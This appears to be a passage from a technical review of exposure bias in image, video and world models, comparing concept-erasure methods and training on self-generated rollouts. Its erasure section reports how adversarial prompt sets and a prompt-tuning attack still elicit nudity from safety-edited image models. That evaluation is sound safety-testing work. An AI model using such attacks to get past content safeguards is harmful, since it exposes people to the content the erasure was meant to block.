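Obliviate is clearly better than EAR on Janus-Pro, mainly because it erases at least as much without damaging the images. It beats negative prompting by a large margin for both models on Ring-A-Bell, but the two methods are almost equal for Janus-Pro on T2I-RiskyPrompt. The Ring-A-Bell percentages appear to come from 95 images per method, so Obliviate's 1.05% would be a single image.

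Logos were the easiest concept to erase. The share of images with a visible Coca-Cola logo fell from 94.6% to 5.2% for Liquid and from 87.8% to 0.2% for Janus-Pro. Gore was the hardest, with detection falling from 87.7% to 39.1% for Liquid but only from 94.74% to 77.83% for Janus-Pro. The gore classifier also flags other disturbing content, which may account for some of the remaining detections.

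How well erasure works depends heavily on the wording of the concept prompt. In Emu3-Gen, a third model, the prompt "Coca-Cola logo" reduced detection to 4.1%, but with a long description of white script on a red background it stayed at 91.2%. For nudity, the longer prompt worked better, and a list of related terms reduced average detection in Emu3-Gen to 4.8%, compared with 27.8% for the single word. A developer who wants to erase a new concept would therefore have to test several prompts, much as Fu and colleagues had to test several safety instructions for language models.

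Erasing several things at once also remains difficult. Shakibania and colleagues erased objects such as parachutes from Janus-Pro by merging adapters (small sets of added weights). When they erased only one or two classes, the objects disappeared completely, but average detection rose to 12.20% with three classes, 25.05% with four and 47.56% with five. The merging may be the cause, because each adapter can disturb the others. EraseFlow, which is not token-based, had a similar problem. When one celebrity was erased, that person was still recognisable in 1.4% of images, compared with 28% for five celebrities and 66% for a hundred.

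All of Obliviate's tests used fixed lists of prompts, so they don't show what would happen if someone searched for prompts that defeat the edited model. EraseFlow's results suggest this could matter. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it reduced nudity on Ring-A-Bell to zero, but the attack that tuned prompts still succeeded a third of the time.

### Does the whole trajectory matter?

Shakibania and colleagues argue that harmful content builds up over a sequence of dependent tokens, so training should cover the whole sequence. They support this with sample images from Liquid during training to erase the Coca-Cola logo. Updates on one token at a time had erased nothing after 40 steps, while updates on full rollouts had a visible effect within 20.

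The two methods in this comparison receive very different amounts of training. Forty single-token updates use 40 target tokens, while 20 full rollouts use 20,480. If the logo covered a tenth of the picture, the single-token version would have trained on about four logo tokens and the full version on about 2,000. A single-token update is also much weaker than its supposed counterpart in diffusion models, because a diffusion step covers the entire picture, while one token in Liquid covers about 0.1% of it.

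The full-rollout loss is the average of the losses at single positions, and the update treats the teacher's image as fixed. Training on one randomly chosen position per update, with the same targets and KL loss, would therefore give the same gradient on average. Full rollouts reduce noise in the gradient but don't change what the student learns. This is useful in practice because the teacher has to generate most of an image anyway before it can supply a target at a late position.

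The training also does not use the student's own output. At first the student is a copy of the teacher, so the teacher's images are also typical of the student. As erasure succeeds, the student stops producing such images, but training continues on them. The method is therefore off-policy and does not directly address exposure bias. It trains the student to change course when an image already contains the start of a logo, which resembles the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues. But it provides little training on the half-altered images that the student produces once its predictions have changed.

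The loss is not a sequence-level KL to the target either. By the chain rule, forward KL over whole images would require prefixes from the target distribution, but Obliviate takes them from the teacher under the concept prompt, which is the distribution that the target points away from. The target also has a problem familiar from constrained decoding. Multiplied over a whole image $x$, its probabilities come to

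$$\frac{p_\varnothing(x)}{\prod_k Z_k}\left(\frac{P(c\mid x)}{P(c)}\right)^{-\eta},$$

where $P(c\mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ fits the concept prompt, $P(c)$ is the average of this probability over images from the empty prompt, and $Z_k$ is the number that makes the probabilities at position $k$ add up to 1. The numbers $Z_k$ differ from one image to another. So even a student that matched every target would not simply generate images in proportion to how poorly they fit the concept prompt.

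Supervised fine-tuning also trains on complete images, with a target at every position, but 45% of the images Liquid generated from Ring-A-Bell prompts still contained nudity. Training on the whole sequence is therefore not enough to erase the concept. Fine-tuning could have done worse because the model was trained only on safe partial images, or because nothing in the training pushed it away from the concept.

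Kusumba and colleagues provide the best evidence for a whole-path loss. They trained two diffusion models using rewards from a classifier, one with a balance condition on single steps and the other with the condition on the whole path. On a set of adversarial prompts, nudity appeared in 14.1% of images from the single-step model and 1.7% of images from the whole-path model. However, the single-step version needs rewards for noisy, half-finished images, where a classifier is unreliable, and this could explain the gap just as well.

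*ScaleErasure* and *SACE*, both from 2026, also report success with interventions at only selected scales or tokens. Scales are the levels of detail in autoregressive generators that draw a coarse version of the whole picture first and then refine it, instead of drawing patches row by row. These results suggest that good erasure doesn't require an update at every position, though they don't prove that selective training is better.

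A fair test would hold the number of targets constant. One model could train on all 1,024 positions of one image per update, and another on 16 positions from each of 64 images, with the same kind of targets, KL loss and learning rate. If covering a whole trajectory is valuable in itself, the first model should do better. Based on the equations, the second should do better, if anything, because targets from different images are less redundant.

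A second comparison would vary whether the partial images come from the teacher, the current student or the target distribution, again with equal numbers of targets. If the student's own images gave better erasure at the same FID, that would be evidence of exposure bias in this setting. Both comparisons would need attacks that adapt to each edited model. They would also need several runs, since a difference of one or two images on Ring-A-Bell could easily be chance.

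## Experiments with diffusion and video models

A diffusion model depends on its own earlier predictions even though it does not generate its output in order, because each denoising step starts from the result of the last. In training, the input is a real image with a known amount of noise added, whereas during generation it is whatever the model has produced so far. A video model that generates frames in order has this mismatch across both denoising steps and frames.

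A diffusion model revises the whole picture at each denoising step, so it has more chances to repair a mistake than a model that never changes earlier tokens. The number of steps also doesn't grow with the size of the picture. But the early, noisy steps determine the composition, so a wrong number of objects may be impossible to fix by the time the details appear.

### Early remedies for image diffusion

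Ning and colleagues proposed a simple remedy in *Input Perturbation Reduces Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models* (2023), which imitates the model's errors with extra noise. Ordinary training mixes a clean image $x_0$ with noise $\epsilon$. Their version adds a second noise term $\xi$:

$$y_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,(\epsilon+\gamma\xi).$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the image remains at step $t$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the perturbation. The network must still predict $\epsilon$, so it learns to handle inputs with small errors. With $\gamma=0.1$, the total noise is only 0.5% larger. The method assumes that prediction errors resemble Gaussian noise. Ning and colleagues kept $\gamma$ constant across steps for simplicity, although they thought this was probably not optimal.

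Their later analysis, *Elucidating the Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models* (2023), instead corrects the model during sampling. The network predicts more noise when it works from its own intermediate images than it did in training. Epsilon Scaling shrinks each prediction by a chosen factor, without retraining, which brought 20-step sampling closer to the training conditions on small photographs and faces. *Mitigating Exposure Bias in Discriminator Guided Diffusion Models* (2023) explains that the first step has the same kind of input in training and sampling, because both start from pure noise, but the inputs differ from the second step on.

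Epsilon Scaling scales the predicted noise by one number per step, so any drift it removes is a systematic error of scale. It can't detect errors in the content of an image, such as a hand with six fingers.

### SOAR: one step off the path

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SOAR*, train on errors that the current model actually makes. Their image model follows a straight path between a clean image $z_0$ and noise $z_1$, with $z_\sigma=(1-\sigma)z_0+\sigma z_1$ at noise level $\sigma$. Each update has four steps:

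1. Mix a real image with noise.
2. Let the current model take one denoising step from there.
3. Add some of the same noise $z_1$ back to the result, at several levels.
4. Train the model to head from each of these states to the original image.

At a drifted state $z'$, the target direction is

$$v_{\text{corr}}=\frac{z'-z_0}{\sigma}.$$

If the state hasn't drifted, this equals the ordinary target, $z_1-z_0$. The real image therefore provides a target for drifted states without a teacher, whereas drifted text often has no such target.

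The correction isn't quite right, though, for much the same reason that Huszár gave against scheduled sampling. Suppose an image is a single number, either −1 or +1 with equal probability. At a noise level of 0.5, a state of 0.10 came from +1 with probability 60%. A perfect model would move it to about 0.12 at noise level 0.4, where the probability of +1 is 71%. But SOAR pairs the new state with the image it started from, which is +1 only 60% of the time. Even before any noise is added back, this target pulls a perfect model's prediction too close to the midpoint between −1 and +1. The error shrinks with smaller steps. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a drifted state could reasonably lead to a different image, and they keep the drift small by taking only one step.

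The SOAR experiments used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 286,119 captioned images. GenEval tests whether a picture contains the right objects in the right arrangement, and the text score measures how accurately the model renders words.

| Training | GenEval | Text | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.59 | 5.36 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.70 | 0.64 | 5.35 |
| SOAR | 0.78 | 0.67 | 5.46 |

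Both kinds of training ran for 10,000 updates, but SOAR also trains on extra states for each image and runs the model more often. The paper doesn't include a version that perturbs the same number of extra states with random noise instead of the model's own step. That comparison would show how much the model's own errors matter.

On a smaller set of attractive images, SOAR reached an aesthetic score of 5.94, against 5.87 for Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that trained directly on that score. However, Flow-GRPO trained only a small set of added weights, while SOAR trained the whole model. Qin and colleagues also cite an earlier result in which Flow-GRPO raised GenEval from 0.63 to 0.95, far above SOAR's 0.78. They have not yet measured whether SOAR makes the images less varied.

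### Matching distributions without matching examples

Unlike SOAR, distribution matching distillation (DMD) does not need a real image as a target for each sample. Yin, Gharbi and colleagues (2023) developed it in *One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation* to replace a slow diffusion model with a generator $G_\theta$ that turns noise $z$ into an image $x$ in a single step.

The method relies on the score, the gradient of the log density, which is the direction in which a small change to an image would make it more probable. Let $s_{\text{real}}$ be the score of real images and $s_{\text{fake}}$ the score of the generator's own images. The gradient of reverse KL is then

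$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{fake}}\,\|\,p_{\text{real}})=\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\big(s_{\text{fake}}(x)-s_{\text{real}}(x)\big)\frac{\partial G_\theta(z)}{\partial\theta}\right],\qquad x=G_\theta(z).$$

Training descends this gradient, so it moves each generated image along $s_{\text{real}}-s_{\text{fake}}$. Suppose each image is one brightness value $x$. Real and generated values both have mean 0, but the real variance is 1 and the generated variance is 0.25. The real score is then $-x$ and the fake score is $-4x$. Subtracting the fake score from the real one gives $3x$, which pushes the samples apart until the variances match. The real score alone would pull every sample to zero, the most probable value.

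Yin and colleagues use two diffusion models to estimate scores, since a diffusion model's denoising prediction implies a score. One is a frozen copy of the original model, and the other keeps training on the generator's latest images. Both receive the images with noise added, because without noise a generated image might lie where real images have practically no probability and the score is undefined or unreliable.

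The same calculation works for a whole video if $x$ contains every frame. In a simple example, each video has two frames, and each frame is reduced to one brightness value with mean 0 and variance 1. The two values have a correlation of 0.9 in real videos, but the generator samples them independently. Each frame still has the right distribution, so a frame-by-frame comparison cannot detect the error. For the video $(1,-1)$, the real score is $(-10,10)$ and the fake score is $(-1,1)$. The difference, $(-9,9)$, pushes the two brightness values toward each other. The loss therefore penalises flicker between frames without comparing the video with a particular real one.

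Because DMD minimises reverse KL, it can miss whole kinds of image. Yin and colleagues saw this in a toy example with two clusters, where the generator covered only the nearer one. They added a second loss that trains the generator to match the original model's output on a modest set of stored noise inputs. With both losses, their one-step generator came close to the original Stable Diffusion in quality and took 90 milliseconds per image instead of 2,590.

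The image literature uses "trajectory distillation" for nearly the opposite approach. *One-step Diffusion Models with $f$-Divergence Distribution Matching* (2025) defines it as training the student to copy the teacher's path from noise to image, whereas distribution matching does not constrain that path.

### Self Forcing

Teacher forcing trains a video model to continue real frames. Diffusion Forcing adds noise to those frames, which narrows the gap between training and generation but still starts from real footage. The later *Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the model generate the whole clip during training, with each frame based on the ones it has already produced, and trains it with a loss on the complete video. According to *Self Gradient Forcing* (2026), this is distribution matching distillation (DMD) with a teacher that sees all the frames at once.

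Generating a clip for every update would normally be very slow. *Self Forcing* speeds this up by using a model that needs few denoising steps, four in the version that *Deep Forcing* (2025) describes. It also stores the network's internal representations of earlier frames, so the model doesn't have to process them again, and passes gradients through only part of the computation.

Huang and colleagues report that the resulting model streams video in real time on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, with a delay of under a second. They describe its quality as equal to or better than that of much slower models that process the whole clip together. The speed is impressive, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exposure bias, because the models differ in architecture and training objective as well as in the source of the frames.

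The whole-video loss also doesn't train everything that affects the video. *Self Gradient Forcing* points out that in this kind of training, a loss on later frames trains the model to read its stored history better but not to write a more useful history. In the two-frame example, the loss can still move the first frame toward the second, but it doesn't account for how changing the first frame would change the second frame the model generates. On-policy distillation in text usually drops a similar part of the gradient.

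Training a video model on its own generated frames doesn't remove all drift. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) cites observations of colour shift and blurring after such training, and concludes that the mismatch between training and inference can't be the only cause.

### GeoStream: errors that return through geometry

Some video models let the user steer a camera through the scene. *GeoStream* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) helps the model follow the requested path by giving it a rough, incomplete picture of what comes next. To make this picture, a separate network estimates depth in the latest frame after every chunk of four frames. The program then turns that frame into a cloud of coloured points and renders them from the next camera position.

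An error such as a warped wall can therefore affect later frames both directly, because the model continues from it, and indirectly, because it distorts the guide. To prepare the model for both effects, Zhao, Wang and colleagues train it first with teacher forcing and then with DMD on its own rollouts, using guides rendered from the frames it generates.

They compared three versions on 81-frame tours of houses. FVD is the video counterpart of FID, and the last three columns measure how far the generated video's camera path departs from the requested one. Lower is better in every column.

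| Guides used in training | FVD | Overall path error | Local movement error | Rotation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From real frames | 126.3 | 1.060 | 0.116 | 0.356 |
| From real frames, with noise | 123.2 | 1.090 | 0.076 | 0.172 |
| From the model's own frames | 98.1 | 0.816 | 0.032 | 0.162 |

Noise accounted for about half of the improvement in local movement and 95% of the improvement in rotation. Zhao, Wang and colleagues call the gain from noise marginal, which is fair only for video quality and overall path error. Training on the model's own errors mattered most for overall path error, where mistakes add up.

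They also conclude that closing the geometric loop was the critical factor. But they present the first of the three schemes as teacher forcing in their diagram, and if that is right, the last version also changed the video frames used in training and the loss. Training a model with DMD on its own frames, but with guides from real ones, would separate the effect of closing the loop from the effect of those other changes.

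### Noise without any rollout

Noise works much better in *RAE-AR* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which studies an autoregressive image model. The model generates 256 tokens row by row, and each token is a list of numbers instead of an entry in a fixed vocabulary. Yu and colleagues wanted to use tokens from networks built for image recognition. These tokens have 768 numbers each, while those from a standard image encoder have 16. The larger tokens reconstructed images about as well by FID, but the autoregressive model generated very poor images with them.

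Their main remedy is to add Gaussian noise to the tokens during training, so that the model learns to continue from slightly wrong ones. They also rescale each token to have mean 0 and variance 1. The table gives FID for three recognition networks, and recall, which estimates how much of the variety of real images the model covers.

| Token source | FID, ordinary training | FID, noise | FID, noise and rescaling | Recall, ordinary training | Recall, noise |
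|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 15.1 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 0.474 | 0.429 |
| SigLIP2 | 34.1 | 6.8 | 6.1 | 0.518 | 0.330 |
| MAE | 67.6 | 22.6 | 9.1 | 0.582 | 0.439 |

With SigLIP2, noise alone reduced FID by four fifths, even though the model never continued its own output in training. The standard encoder still did better, with an FID of 3.2. Recall fell in all three cases, so part of the improvement in quality came with a loss of variety. SigLIP2's results got worse when the noise strength exceeded 0.3.

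Yu and colleagues attribute the gain to less exposure bias and argue that larger tokens make the problem worse. The size of the gain makes exposure bias a plausible explanation, but adding noise is also a standard way to prevent overfitting. They didn't report results for the standard encoder with added noise, which would have helped test whether large tokens benefit more from the noise. Rescaling alone lowered the training loss but made the images worse for two of the three networks. This is consistent with a gap between training and use, although losses on differently scaled tokens aren't strictly comparable.

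### Planning in unfamiliar states

A world model predicts the result of an action, so a planner can use it to try out many plans before acting. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that training such a model on its own rollouts addresses the wrong problem. The planner may consider actions that lead far outside the training data, where the model's predictions can be badly wrong.

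Let $D(u)$ be the true cost of plan $u$ and $\hat D(u)$ the predicted cost. If $\hat u$ is the plan with the lowest predicted cost and $u^*$ the best plan, then

$$D(\hat u)-D(u^*)\;\le\;2\,\sup_u\big|\hat D(u)-D(u)\big| .$$

Suppose one plan has a predicted and true cost of 2, while another has a predicted cost of 1 but a true cost of 10. The planner chooses the second, which costs 8 more than the first. You et al. call a plan that looks better than it is in this way a hole. A model can be perfectly accurate on its training distribution and still contain a hole, because an average over familiar states gives no weight to the state where the prediction fails.

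They also claim that rollout training reduces errors only in familiar states, has no effect on holes, and so doesn't change the planner's success rate. Their experiments give this last claim little support. On PushT, a task of pushing an object into place, success averaged 84.7% after single-step training and 91.3% after rollout training. On TwoRoom, a navigation task, the figures were 88.0% and 88.7%. Each method had only three runs, and one weak run explains part of the PushT difference, so the improvement could be chance. But it might also be real, because they treat errors in familiar and unfamiliar states as separate even though one network with shared weights makes both kinds of prediction.

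The narrower claim has better support. Across all runs, the usual validation loss had almost no correlation with success (0.02), while accuracy in states the planner could reach had a correlation of 0.62. A planner searches for whatever the model rates too favourably, much as an attacker searches for an opening that a language model will continue, and neither target has to appear in the model's own rollouts.

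GeoStream's tests with unusual camera movements come closest to this problem in video. The requested movements ranged from one eighth to eight times their normal size, and the model followed the scale well. Zhao, Wang and colleagues attribute this to the geometric guide, not to rollout training.

### Why images differ from text

Small errors are easier to simulate in images than in text. A slightly noisy patch usually has nearly the same correct continuation as the clean one, so RAE-AR can add noise during training and keep the original target. A word can't be altered slightly in this way, and a different word often needs a different continuation. Scheduled sampling still keeps the original target, so it can end up teaching errors such as "cold tea".

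A video model can also learn from gradients passed back through its pixels. DMD's gradient can make a patch slightly darker or move an edge, but it can't make a sampled word slightly more like another word. One can represent words as continuous vectors and add noise to them, but *Distribution Matching Distillation for Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cautions that matching the noisy distributions doesn't automatically recover the original distribution over discrete text. Language models therefore usually learn from rewards on whole outputs or from a teacher's predictions at each token.

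Another advantage of the video teacher in *Self Forcing* is that it evaluates each frame using the entire clip, including later frames. A language-model teacher that processes text from left to right evaluates each token using only the tokens before it.

Drift is also easier to measure in video than in text. Colours shift and edges blur visibly from frame to frame, and GeoStream's camera error compares the output with a path the user specified. A language model can write fluent sentences about an officer at "Moth City" without any comparable sign of an error. Most video scores still miss some errors. FVD, for example, compares collections of clips, so it can miss a single implausible event. Also, 81 frames are only a few seconds of video at ordinary playback speeds.
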